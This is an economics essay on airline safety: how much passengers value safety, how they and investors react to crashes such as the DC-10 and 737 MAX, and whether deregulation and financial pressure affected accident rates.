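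A Swedish survey by Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues separates fear from risk more clearly by asking people what they would pay for the same reduction in the same risk of death when travelling by air and by taxi. People offered more than twice as much for the flight. Follow-up questions showed that many suffered more mentally when flying and would pay to suffer less. Andersson and Treich suggest another explanation, that respondents did not believe the two risks were equal, although they had been told so. *Willingness to pay for airline security* (Shahrabani and Teitler Regev, 2018) also found that more fearful and less optimistic people would pay more for safe and secure flights.

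Psychologists can explain fairly well why aviation provokes this reaction. Paul Slovic and others found that people's ratings of a risk depend heavily on how much they dread it and how unfamiliar it seems, and that death counts alone explain the ratings poorly. Flying had the highest dread score in Fischhoff's 1978 survey. Unlike drivers, passengers have no control over the vehicle, and a plane crash can kill hundreds of people at once, while road deaths come one or two at a time. People dread other kinds of transport accident too, and one British estimate put the VSL for accidents on the London Underground about 50 per cent above the value for roads.

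If half of what a Swedish passenger would pay for extra safety is for peace of mind, she gets that half only from precautions she notices. Better maintenance would make her safer, but she wouldn't see it and so wouldn't feel calmer. A reassuring announcement might calm her even if it had no effect on safety. An airline that follows its customers' wishes could therefore spend too much on visible precautions and too little on the ones that prevent deaths.

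### Why survey answers mislead

People say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do, because they don't have to spend the money. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Researchers try to reduce it by asking respondents how sure they are and keeping only the confident answers. Two reviews that pooled estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) in road safety, by Miller in 2000 and by de Blaeij and colleagues in 2003, both found significantly higher values in surveys than in studies of real behaviour. Surveys about flying on the Boeing 737 MAX are subject to the same bias.

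People also respond too little to the size of the risk reduction. Someone who would pay $5 to remove a risk of 1 in a million should pay nearly $10 to remove a risk of 2 in a million. If she offers only $6, her value of a statistical life (VSL) is $5 million by the first answer and $3 million by the second, so a researcher can change the result by asking about a different risk reduction. Andersson and Treich report that respondents usually offer somewhat more for a bigger reduction, but the increase is seldom close to proportional.

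One reason is that tiny probabilities are hard to think about. Andersson and Svensson (2007), in *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, tested this on 200 Swedish students and found that those with higher cognitive ability gave answers closer to what the theory predicts. Some researchers have got nearly proportional answers by showing the risk as an array of dots, but others have had less success with the same aid.

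Flying is about the worst case for asking people what they would pay for safety. Suppose a passenger says she would pay $10 to halve the risk of her flight. Taken literally, her answer implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $274 million. More likely, $10 just struck her as a reasonable sum to spend on safety. Carlsson and colleagues found a hint of this in their survey, where people offered more for the same reduction in risk when the journey's original price was higher.

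The wording of survey questions also affects the estimates. Estimates of the value of a statistical life in road safety range from $150,000 to about $36 million in 2005 dollars, and the highest comes from a study that asked people how much compensation they would want for accepting more risk. In theory, the compensation people want for a small increase in risk should be almost the same as what they would pay for an equally small reduction.

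### What buyers of cars and aircraft actually pay

Economists usually trust purchases more than surveys, and car sales provide plenty of data. They commonly collect the prices of many models and estimate how price varies with each feature, including the risk of death. If buyers pay $1,000 more for an otherwise identical car that cuts their risk of death by 1 in 10,000 over its life, their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. We learn less from studies of single safety products, because someone who buys a $50 bicycle helmet thinks it is worth at least $50 but might have paid $500.

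It is hard to compare cars that differ only in safety. Safer cars tend to be better in other ways that researchers can't fully measure, so some of the apparent price of safety may be what buyers pay for other features, such as a quieter ride. Buyers also act on the risk as they see it, which may differ from the risk in the accident statistics.

Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, avoided the first problem. In the 1990s US law required carmakers to fit air bags by set deadlines. Each model had them as standard or not at all, so they could compare the prices of used cars made just before the change with those of otherwise similar cars made just after it. A driver's air bag prevented about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles. For a driver with a VSL of $10 million, that is worth $200 a year, or $2,000 over ten years before discounting.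 In 1991 buyers paid $2,000 to $8,000 extra for an air bag, in 2010 dollars.

Air bags were rare in 1991, so only the keenest buyers got them and the premium reflected their tastes. As air bags spread, less keen buyers had to be persuaded too, and the premium fell by $300 to $1,100 a year. By following the fall, Rohlfs and colleagues could estimate how the VSL varies from one buyer to another:

| Position among car buyers | Estimated VSL, 2010 dollars |
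|---|---|
| 25th percentile | −$9.6 million to $2.9 million |
| Median | $6.6 million to $13.0 million |
| 75th percentile | $7.8 million to $18.5 million |

In the published version, Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015) narrow their estimate of the median to between $9 million and $11 million, which they still call imprecise. Savage expected airline passengers to differ a good deal in how much they value safety, and car buyers evidently do.

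Rohlfs and colleagues think the negative values reflect buyers' distrust of air bags rather than an absurd willingness to pay for more danger. In 1996 and 1997 the press reported that air bags could endanger young children and short drivers, and by the early 2000s the premium had dropped below zero.

Other studies of real decisions give much lower figures. Ashenfelter and Greenstone looked at American states that chose whether to allow faster driving, which saves time but causes more deaths, and estimated a VSL of $2.1 million. Another team studied when Alaskan crab captains chose to put to sea in bad weather, and got values between −$1.2 million and $2.2 million. Rohlfs and colleagues object that politicians may not share their voters' preferences, and that crab fishing was the most dangerous job in the country, so the people who do it are not typical. These seem like good objections. Still,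 at $2.1 million, halving the risk of an average flight is worth 8 cents.

There is also evidence from aviation, though it comes from people who fly themselves. Bentley, Berardino and colleagues (1991), in *Estimates Of Aviators' Willingness-To-Pay For General Aviation Safety*, compared the prices and fatal accident rates of 96 models of mostly private aircraft. Safer models cost more, after allowing for speed, size, age and other features. Pilots would pay about $2,430 a year for one fewer fatal accident per 100,000 flying hours. At the typical 188 flying hours a year, that is roughly $1.3 million for each fatal accident avoided. Such an accident killed about 1.7 people, so the VSL was about $740,000 in 1986 dollars, or a little over $2 million today.

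That may be too low, because some models have bad records only because inexperienced pilots fly them, and a good pilot would pay nothing to avoid that part of the risk. But the study shows that buyers will pay for safer aircraft when they can tell which ones they are. The aircraft in this sample averaged two fatal accidents per 100,000 hours. Airliners have far fewer, so passengers have much less evidence for judging which models are safer.

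### Did safety sell in 1956?

Ford made the best-known attempt to sell safety to car buyers. Its 1956 models had stronger door latches, a recessed steering wheel and a mirror that swivelled away. A padded dashboard and sun visors cost $18 extra, or $27 with two front seat belts, according to *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*. Curbside Classic, a car history website, says Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, pushed the "Lifeguard" campaign through the company's bureaucracy and made safety one of the car's main selling points.

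The usual account is that Ford's 1956 safety campaign failed. The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, states that the campaign did not raise car sales and that many in the industry concluded "Safety doesn't sell." Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* also says that promoting safety did nothing for sales, and adds that Chevrolet offered belts and padding the same year but promoted them little.

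Some historians go further and claim that the campaign drove customers away. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* finds little evidence for that, since Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet in 1956 or the years after. Much of the industry had a bad year in 1956, with Buick's production falling by 22 per cent and Plymouth's by 18 per cent. Ford dropped the safety theme for 1957 and narrowly took first place in sales, but it also had a new car that year, so the result is weak evidence of the advertisements' effect.

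Total sales are a poor measure of demand for safety, and the options buyers chose are a better one. About one new-car buyer in seven ordered seat belts, far more than Ford had expected. That seems like a respectable start for a device most drivers had never used.

It is still strange that the other six did not. The two belts cost $9, or about $105 in today's money. A buyer with a VSL of only $2 million should have bought them if they cut the risk of death by 1 in 19,000 over the life of the car. Road accidents killed about 1 American in 4,400 every year in the mid-1950s, so over ten years the belts had to remove only about 2 per cent of the risk to be worth buying. Belts do far better than that if people wear them. These buyers either put a very low value on their lives, didn't believe the belts worked, or didn't expect to wear them.

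### Low value or poor information?

The same puzzle comes up whenever people spend little on safety. What someone will pay is roughly

willingness to pay = VSL × the cut in risk that she believes she is getting

and a purchase reveals only the product of the two. The passenger who would pay only 28 cents for the airline's precaution, because she notices a fifth of its benefit, looks just like a well-informed one with a VSL of $2.8 million.

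A minimum safety standard harms well-informed people who would have accepted the risk to save money. If people have the facts wrong, it gives them what they would have chosen with better information, though a clear label such as a crash-test rating might do the same with less compulsion.

Air bags offer some evidence that what people will pay for safety depends heavily on their beliefs about the product. Ford and General Motors were slower than Chrysler to fit air bags and claimed that customers would not pay the cost. In 1990 only 29 per cent of consumers said they would pay $500 (about $800 in 2010 dollars) for one. Over ten years of driving, an air bag was worth that price to anyone with a VSL above $4 million, and the used-car prices suggest that more than half of buyers were above that level. By 1992, after a high-profile advertising campaign by Chrysler, the share willing to pay had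 risen to 44 per cent. The value people put on their own lives can't have changed much in two years, so they had probably learned more about air bags or come to trust them. The later fall in the premium after the bad publicity also suggests that beliefs affected what people would pay.

Low valuation of safety is a better explanation for the private pilots. They know more about aircraft than almost any other buyer and chose a dangerous way to travel, and their value of a statistical life (VSL) was still low. Income also explains some of the variation. Carmakers put air bags in luxury cars first because richer buyers wanted them more.

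We don't need either explanation for airline passengers, because a well-informed passenger who values her life at the full $14.2 million would pay only 52 cents to halve the risk of an average flight. Booking the cheapest ticket is therefore almost no evidence of how much passengers care about safety. The Dutch passengers would pay at least €72 for a flight that felt one point safer. On those numbers, an airline has far more to gain from seeming safe than from being safe, unless the appearance of safety depends on actual safety.

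## How passengers and investors react to crashes

A crash gives the public its clearest evidence about an airline's safety, and passengers their best chance to punish carelessness. Their reaction matters because airlines can insure against most of the direct costs of an accident but not against losing customers, as Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) point out in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*. However, the prospect of losing customers is a weak deterrent if they come back within weeks.

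### Lost custom after American crashes

Borenstein and Zimmerman estimated how many passengers an airline would normally have carried in the months after a fatal crash and compared this with the number it did carry. Their data cover US airlines from 1960 to 1985. They found virtually no effect up to 1977. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, according to Rose, airlines lost an average of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic in total over four months, mostly in the first two. An airline that normally carries a million passengers a month would lose 100,000 to 150,000 in all. These estimates are uncertain because they barely reach statistical significance.

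The lack of a reaction before 1978 is striking because airlines could not then freely cut fares to refill their seats, so a boycott should have shown up clearly in passenger numbers.

Borenstein and Zimmerman also looked at share prices, which reflect the profits that investors expect. After 62 crashes with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 per cent on the first day of trading and 1.5 per cent over two days, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. However, the lost traffic after the 13 later crashes implies an average revenue loss of more than $100 million. Moses and Savage give lower figures for an average-sized airline, $4.5 million off the share value and about $40 million of lost revenue, but the ratio is similar. Lower costs can't explain the gap between lost revenue and lost share value, because an airline saves little by flying with empty seats.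 Either the traffic estimates are too high or investors underreacted.

The next table converts Rose's figures into today's money and shows how much each loss would justify spending per flight to halve a risk of one crash per 10 million flights. The calculation is for an aircraft carrying 150 passengers, all of whom would die in a crash.

| Loss from a crash | Size of the loss | Worth spending per flight |
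|---|---|---|
| Fall in the airline's share value | $30 million | $1.50 |
| Airline's lost revenue | $250 million | $12.50 |
| Passengers' deaths, at a VSL of $14.2 million | $2.1 billion | $106.50 |

Even on the higher estimate, the loss of customers gives the airline only about 12 per cent of the incentive it would have if it bore its passengers' losses itself. Borenstein and Zimmerman likewise conclude that the fall in share value is real but quite small compared with the accident's total cost to society.

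Part of that fall reflects higher insurance costs rather than lost passengers. Rose describes a study by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney of 34 crashes between 1964 and 1987 that involved pilot error. The airlines' shares fell by about 2.3 per cent in two days, or $31 million in 1990 dollars. Higher insurance premiums over the following years would account for about $10 million of that. After 22 crashes in which the airline was not at fault, the fall was about half as large. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors do not mark down the shares of airlines that are not at fault, but Rose notes that the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

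### Switching airlines or staying on the ground

Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly than those in America. Savage reports that Wong and Yeh studied Taiwanese crashes from 1981 to 1999 and found that an airline lost about 22 per cent of its monthly traffic for two and a half months after a crash. If the loss was steady, it adds up to 55 per cent of one month's traffic, four or five times the American loss, though Savage calls the two results similar. Other airlines also lost about 5 per cent of their passengers for a while.

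The prospect of losing passengers to a more careful rival gives an airline a reason to prevent crashes. That deterrent is weaker when a crash puts people off flying altogether, because careful airlines then lose business over another airline's mistake.

In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) tried to distinguish passengers switching to other airlines from a general fear of flying. An airline that competes with the crashed carrier on many routes should gain from switching, while one that shares no routes with it can only lose from the fear of flying. They measured how much each airline's markets overlapped with the crashed carrier's and tested whether airlines with more overlap did better on the stock market after the crash. They found evidence of both switching and a loss that spread to other airlines.

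This may explain why Borenstein and Zimmerman saw so little change in other airlines' traffic, since the gains and losses would partly cancel out. Taken at face value, their figures imply that most people who avoided the crashed airline stayed at home, which Rose finds hard to believe.

In *The Effects of the Occurrence of Aviation Accidents on Air Passengers*, Liang, Prommawin and Thanabordeekij (2023) used data from 169 countries between 1970 and 2020 to examine whether accidents discourage flying in general. They report that accidents reduce total passenger numbers, but also that passenger numbers rise with the number of less serious incidents, presumably because countries with more flights have more incidents. This correlation makes it hard to trust the finding about accidents as a measure of cause and effect.

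The clearest case of people giving up flying followed the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. US airlines carried 19 per cent fewer passengers that November than a year earlier. In August 2002 they still carried about 13 per cent fewer than expected from earlier growth (Barnett, *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies*, INFORMS, 2020).

### The DC-10

Travellers can also avoid a type of aircraft. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed on take-off in Chicago and killed 273 people. The FAA grounded every US-registered DC-10 for more than a month. In *After the Crash* (1983), Arnold Barnett and Anthony LoFaso compared airlines' market shares on 18 routes before and after the accident. They detected no reluctance to fly the DC-10 less than a year after the crash, but they had no data on fares, so discounts might have hidden some reluctance.

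They could also have missed a short-lived boycott, because they compared periods about six months either side of the crash. In July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, after a mechanical failure, and this time the FAA left the type in service. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) tracks bookings from the first weeks after that crash, using reservations from travel agencies in five states. In those first few weeks, more than a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another aircraft. Within two months, bookings were back to within 10 per cent of normal. The airlines do not seem to have cut DC-10 fares to win passengers back.

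So a large share of passengers knew which aircraft they were booking and were willing to change their plans, but not for long. Henry Harteveldt, a travel analyst and former airline marketer, remembers a more lasting effect. In Travel Market Report's *Many Consumers Don't Want to Fly the 737 Max When it Returns*, he recalls that TWA's market research still found some resistance to the DC-10 in the mid-1980s, and that TWA won customers by advertising its Lockheed L-1011s. But a dislike found in market research may not affect many bookings, and TWA had an obvious interest in prolonging it.

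The manufacturer's shareholders were more alarmed than the passengers. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10 per cent of its market value, or roughly $100 million, in the four days after the Chicago crash, and another 10 per cent when the FAA grounded the aircraft. The shares recovered some of this loss as the evidence began to point to poor maintenance. After the Sioux City crash, the shares fell 0.9 per cent on a day when the market fell 0.7 per cent, even though early reports blamed the design of the hydraulic system.

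Rose thinks the difference may be due to the FAA, which in 1979 stopped McDonnell Douglas's customers from flying the DC-10 and might have demanded an expensive redesign. American's shares fell by 5.3 per cent on news of the grounding and those of other airlines with DC-10s fell by 2.9 per cent, while shares in airlines without them were unaffected. Investors seem to have feared regulatory action at least as much as a boycott.

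### Words and deeds on the 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX were a harder test of travellers' stated fears. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. A flight-control system that the FAA had approved contributed to both. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

Surveys suggested that many passengers would avoid the Boeing 737 MAX. In December 2019 Bank of America found that only 20 per cent of Americans who knew of the controversy would readily board the aircraft, though half of all respondents had never heard of the controversy. Boeing's surveys that month implied that more than 40 per cent of potential travellers planned to avoid the aircraft. *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes* (Zhang, 2020) describes another survey, in which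 half of respondents said they would pay more to fly on a different aircraft.

Barnett didn't believe them, and predicted in the INFORMS article, published in February 2020, that the MAX would be flying full soon after its return. His best precedent was from 2017, when staff dragged a bleeding passenger off a United Airlines flight. Among people who knew about the incident, 79 per cent told pollsters they would choose American Airlines over United, other things being equal, while 21 per cent preferred United. Some 44 per cent said they would pay 30 per cent more and change planes to avoid United. But any boycott was too small to detect, and United's traffic and profits rose.

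Zhang, a master's student at MIT whom Barnett supervised, checked the prediction against real bookings before the MAX returned. American planned to put the plane on five of its 12 daily flights from Miami to New York's LaGuardia airport from 18 August 2020. On 1 March, before the pandemic had cut demand, Zhang used the airline's online seat maps to count the occupied seats on every flight in the two weeks before and after the planned switch. The five flights averaged 29.6 occupied seats before that date and 29.0 after. Their share of the day's bookings fell from 51.4 to 50.1 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

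After allowing for fares and the day of the week, Zhang estimated that the switch had lowered the five flights' share of the day's bookings by 3.6 percentage points, or about 7 per cent of their usual customers. This drop could be due to chance. But if 40 per cent of their customers had avoided the MAX, the flights' share would have fallen below 40 per cent, and Zhang could hardly have missed it. An Air Canada route from Calgary to Toronto showed no sign of avoidance either, but those data come from April 2020, when many flights had no bookings.

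This is good evidence against a mass boycott among people who booked a Miami flight almost six months ahead. Many of them were probably going on holiday, and business travellers may behave differently. Some may also not have noticed the aircraft type, which some booking sites show only to customers who click for details.

The MAX returned to commercial service in December 2020, during the pandemic. Airlines were flying all kinds of aircraft with empty seats, so empty seats on the MAX would not have shown that passengers were avoiding it.

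A better opportunity came in January 2024, when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 at 16,000 feet and the FAA grounded similar aircraft. Alaska expected to lose at least $150 million, which Fortune (2024) attributed to rebooking passengers and paying staff overtime. The airline noticed some customers booking elsewhere, but according to Value the Markets' *Boeing pays Alaska Airlines $160 million in compensation*, it said February and March both turned out better than it had expected. Alaska Air Group (2024) reported record first-quarter revenue and $162 million in compensation from Boeing. United lost $124 million in the same quarter, and its chief executive told investors that it would have made a profit without the grounding (Fortune, 2024).

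Both airlines lost money mainly because they couldn't fly the aircraft, but their totals don't show whether nervous customers switched to other aircraft in the same fleet. To find out, researchers would need to count bookings by aircraft type, as Barnett and colleagues did after the Sioux City crash.

The 2018 and 2019 crashes cost Boeing far more than any boycott of the MAX could have cost one airline. *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025) cites an estimate of $21 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees, plus up to $60 billion in indirect losses from 1,200 cancelled orders. Boeing's customers are airlines, which know much more about aircraft than passengers do. But the long grounding and then the pandemic also gave them reasons to cancel, so the lost orders don't reflect only the damage to Boeing's reputation.

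Total traffic is unlikely to show how passengers have reacted to more recent accidents, such as the Air India crash at Ahmedabad that killed 260 people in June 2025. IATA's *Air Passenger Demand Falls 2.2% in May* (2026) attributes the fall in worldwide traffic to war in the Middle East. A change that large would easily hide one airline losing some of its customers.

### Why full aircraft prove little

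Airlines can fill an unpopular flight by making it cheaper. Their pricing software does this automatically, lowering fares on flights that sell slowly and raising them on the alternatives. Studies that count only passengers can therefore understate how much demand an airline loses after a crash. Zotova (2017) studied prices instead in *Post-crash airline pricing*, which covers the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 off California in January 2000. Alaska's fares fell relative to its competitors', but only in the months right after the crash. This suggests that discounts hide part of passengers' reaction to a crash, but only briefly.

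A grounding has the opposite effect on fares. It reduces the number of seats, so prices can rise even if some passengers have become nervous. Divakaruni and Navarro found that Southwest's fares rose by 1.7 per cent, or about $4, on routes where it had used the MAX before March 2019. They attribute the rise entirely to a shortage of aircraft and assume that the crashes did not change demand. During a grounding, passengers also cannot choose whether to fly on the aircraft in the weeks when they are most afraid of it.

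A weak reaction can also be sensible. Suppose a passenger thinks an airline is equally likely to have one fatal crash per 10 million flights or two. After one crash, she should think the higher rate twice as likely as the lower one, which raises her estimate of the risk from 1 in 6.7 million to 1 in 6 million. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the difference is worth 24 cents. She may book with the same airline next month even if she cares a great deal about safety, because she learned very little from the crash.

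Rose concludes from this that researchers can't tell from studies of crashes whether customers would punish an airline for cutting corners. If customers would abandon any airline they caught doing so, airlines might never dare to do it. The remaining crashes would then be mostly bad luck, and passengers would rightly forgive them. Researchers would also see small reactions if customers never punished any airline.

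Two crashes of a new aircraft in five months are much stronger evidence of danger, and people had good reason to avoid the MAX until it was fixed. By the time they could board it again, regulators and pilots had spent well over a year examining it. One traveller told Fortune (2020) that after so much scrutiny it had to be safer than other planes. Barnett expected most people to reason this way. He thought passengers stayed away after the September 2001 attacks because they could imagine another attack at any time, whereas the MAX would fly only once experts agreed that its problems were solved. Yang, Tjiptono and Poon (2023) asked 230 people about avoiding airlines for *An empirical study of airline avoidance after accidents* and also found that trust was central, though they asked about trust in the airline.

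If passengers return because they trust the regulator, their return does not show that the market would have kept the aircraft safe without one.

### Airlines that lost much more

In 2018 debris from an exploding engine broke through the fuselage of a Southwest Airlines aircraft and killed a passenger, the only such death in the airline's 48-year history. Southwest estimated that the accident cost it $100 million in revenue. Though large for a single death, the loss was only about 5 per cent of one month's revenue, since Southwest took in about $22 billion that year. As a share of the business, it was smaller than the average loss that Borenstein and Zimmerman found.

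Malaysia Airlines suffered far worse. In March 2014 its Flight MH370 disappeared on the way to Beijing with 239 people on board, and in July Flight MH17 was shot down over eastern Ukraine, killing 298. Corbet, Efthymiou and colleagues (2021) tracked the airline's shares, fares and bookings in *When lightning strikes twice*. The share price fell by more than 20 per cent after each disaster. The airline cut its cheapest fares by about 7 per cent after the first and about 11 per cent after the second, but customers kept leaving. After seasonal adjustment, traffic from China fell by 17 per cent among the most price-sensitive passengers, and European traffic fell by more than 16 per cent. Within Malaysia, economy traffic fell by less than 5 per cent.

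The government nationalised the airline later that year, and its capacity to Western Europe shrank by more than 70 per cent between 2014 and 2017. The two disasters weren't the only cause, since the company had struggled financially for years. The booking data also come from travel agents and exclude tickets the airline sold directly. Still, the losses were much larger and lasted much longer than any in the American studies.

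It is unclear whether losing passengers after a disaster would teach an airline to be careful. Nobody knows why MH370 disappeared, and 160 flights crossed the same Ukrainian airspace on the day MH17 was attacked. Passengers avoided Malaysia Airlines because it was notorious, whether or not it had been careless. Spending more on maintenance does little to prevent that kind of loss.

The Taiwanese airline TransAsia had two fatal crashes, in July 2014 and February 2015. Suzuki, Phun and Yai (2018) were surveying the public about the first when the second happened, so they could compare opinions before and after the second crash. They argue that customers change how they choose an airline when one carrier has repeated accidents. TransAsia closed in 2016 after heavy losses. Savage suggests that airlines may have a tipping point, a number of crashes within a certain time that makes an ordinary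 carrier notorious, but nobody has yet worked out what that number is.

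## Whether cost pressure has made flying less safe

Some critics of deregulation worry that it leads to hidden cuts to safety. Thayer, for example, wrote in 1986 that competition forces companies "to cheat and cut corners in ways that are dangerous to their customers" (quoted in Rose, 1987, *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*).

### The record since 1978

Rose tested this warning against US airline accidents from 1955 to 1986, counting any event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft. Accidents per departure fell by about 6.4 per cent a year over the period. If competition had made airlines careless, the rate should have risen above its earlier trend after 1978, but it stayed on the trend or slightly below it. Rose later extended the comparison to 1990 and found much the same result, although the rate was slightly above the trend in the last four years.

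The risk of dying on a US domestic jet flight also fell. Barnett and Higgins put it at 1 in 2.5 million for 1971 to 1978 and 1 in 7.4 million for 1979 to 1986.

Oster and Zorn found that the accident rate of established airlines fell by 54 per cent after deregulation. The rate of accidents that began with an equipment failure, which should rise if airlines skimp on maintenance, fell by 71 per cent. Kennet studied the histories of 42 jet engines and found that airlines did wait longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the visits before deregulation had apparently done little for safety.

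The fatal accident rate continued to fall, from one per 2.1 million departures in 1990–1996 to one per 5.7 million in 2004–2010, as calculated from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*. The true improvement was probably larger, because from 1997 the figures include many small commuter aircraft, which had a worse record. According to AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020), the fatal accident rate fell from 0.030 per 100,000 flight hours in 1983–2000 to 0.006 from 2001 onward.

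Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), however, report that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. The two findings are compatible because most accidents kill nobody. Between 1990 and 2000, the total accident rate rose by nearly two-thirds while the fatal accident rate fell by about two-thirds. The 1997 change of definition explains part of the rise in the total rate, but that rate had already jumped in 1995.

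A Colgan Air crash near Buffalo killed 45 passengers in February 2009, and US passenger airlines then went almost 16 years without another major crash. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists two fatal US accidents in 2025. A PSA Airlines jet collided with an Army helicopter near Washington in January, killing 67 people, and a UPS cargo jet lost an engine on take-off from Louisville in November, killing 14.

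Worldwide, the risk of death rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, according to IATA (2026). The five-year average was 0.12. The PSA collision and the Air India crash accounted for more than 77 per cent of the deaths on board in 2025. Two crashes can cause an increase that large even if the underlying risk hasn't changed. Boeing's figures, which omit the Air India crash because its cause was still undetermined, show that the fatal accident rate for jets was 60 per cent lower in the last decade than in the one before.

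### What a falling accident rate can hide

Flying would have become safer after 1978 whether or not America had stopped controlling fares. Rose attributes most of the long decline in the accident rate to technology, such as jet engines, radar, better simulators and warnings that the ground is close. Worldwide, flying has become roughly twice as safe in each decade since the late 1960s, according to MIT News. Many countries went on controlling fares well after America stopped. Competition could have cancelled some of this progress without stopping the accident rate from falling.

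The FAA also tightened safety rules in 1978, requiring better pilot qualifications, training and maintenance from commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. Their passenger death rate then fell by more than half. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after 1978 would attribute that fall to deregulation.

Projecting the old trend forward is a better test, but it can miss quite large effects. Large US airlines had about 20 accidents a year in the mid-1980s, or 160 in eight years. Chance alone could easily move that total by 25 in either direction, so a 15 per cent increase caused by competition could go undetected. Only about one accident in five was fatal, so even an increase of a third in fatal accidents could be due to chance.

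### Airlines short of money

Researchers can get round the problem of improving technology by comparing airlines in the same year. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, did this for 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986, using a model of the form

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, before interest and tax. Rose estimated b, the coefficient on this margin, at −0.97, after accounting for other factors including the length of flights, the airline's experience and the year. A margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) lower was therefore associated with about 7.5 per cent more accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is one extra accident in about four million departures. The estimate is significant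 only at the 10 per cent level.

Accidents also cost airlines money, so low profits could be a result of accidents rather than a cause. Rose used the previous year's profits to reduce this problem. Some managers might also be bad at both making money and keeping aircraft safe. When Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years, the link between low profits and accidents became stronger. This rules out lasting differences between airlines as the main explanation, but temporary troubles, such as a badly managed expansion, could still have hurt profits first and safety later.

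The link was strongest at the smaller airlines, where the same fall in margin went with 17 to 23 per cent more accidents. Rose found no clear link at the largest airlines, which may find it easier to borrow in a bad year or may be watched more closely by the FAA. However, accidents are so rare that Rose could not be confident that large and small airlines really differed. The average airline in the sample had a fatal accident only once every six years.

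Rose therefore also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident and are almost thirty times as common. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents. Among the largest, higher profits were associated with more reports. Airlines have some discretion over what they report, so these results may reflect their candour as much as their safety. But if struggling airlines under-report, the true link between profit and safety at small airlines is stronger than it appears.

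Later American data show a similar pattern. Savage reports that Raghavan and Rhoades found more accidents at less profitable airlines between 1980 and 2002. The link was statistically significant for 18 regional airlines but not for 12 major ones. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020) also found more accidents at less profitable airlines in a sample of 110 carriers from 26 countries.

Canadian results are harder to interpret. Dionne and colleagues studied 120 airlines from 1976 to 1987 and found that, among the smaller ones, those with higher profit margins had more accidents. Small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, so some of the profitable ones may have been making money by neglecting it. Airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety records, as the theory of distressed firms predicts. But among solvent small airlines, those with more debt were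 safer.

Peter Madsen's study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, as summarised by BYU, suggests that airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their recent performance. Each 10 per cent deviation from the profit target went with a 7 per cent lower chance of an accident. A manager who is just short of a target may be tempted to cut spending to reach it, while one who is far from it has less reason to try. This doesn't directly contradict Rose, who measured the level of profit rather than its distance from a target, but it casts doubt on the idea that the poorest airlines are always the most dangerous.

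These studies make it fairly likely that small airlines become somewhat less safe when they are short of money. They do not show that deregulation made airlines less safe, because airlines had financially bad years under regulation too. Even if deregulation had permanently cut every airline's margin by 7.6 percentage points, Rose's estimate implies that the resulting accidents would have offset little more than one year of the industry's normal improvement in safety.

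Passengers might accept that trade if they knew about it. Rose estimates that a margin 5 percentage points lower is associated with at least 15 per cent more fatal accidents, though this figure is imprecise. At the 1979 to 1986 risk of 1 in 7.4 million, a passenger with a value of statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million would pay 29 cents to avoid a 15 per cent increase. If the margin fell because the airline cut its fares, a passenger with a $200 ticket saved about $10.

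### New airlines and ValuJet

Deregulation also let new airlines into the market, and how safe they were in the early years depends on the measure used. Evans found that entrants had fewer than half as many accidents per departure as established carriers, other things equal. Kanafani and Keeler found no significant difference. But Barnett and Higgins calculated that the risk of death between 1979 and 1986 was 1 in 870,000 flights on 19 new jet airlines, against 1 in 11.8 million on the established ones. Those figures imply that the newcomers made about 5 per cent of the flights but contributed about 40 per cent of the total risk.

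Only three of the 19 airlines had a fatal accident, and each had just one, so the result could easily have been different. It also depends on which airlines count as new. World Airways, for example, had flown charters for years before deregulation, and its two accidents in very few scheduled flights gave it a rate of 51 per million departures.

Inexperience may explain some of the deaths. Oster and Zorn attributed 0.60 accidents per million departures to pilot error at the entrants, compared with 0.16 at the former trunk airlines. Rose found that airlines that had flown more miles had fewer fatal accidents.

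Savage concludes that the new airlines of the early 1980s were not noticeably less safe than established ones, but that those of the early 1990s were. ValuJet, the most notorious of the second group, started flying from Atlanta in 1993 and had about 50 aircraft by early 1996. It bought old jets and paid outside companies to do its heavy maintenance. On 11 May 1996, a fire broke out on ValuJet Flight 592 soon after it left Miami. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

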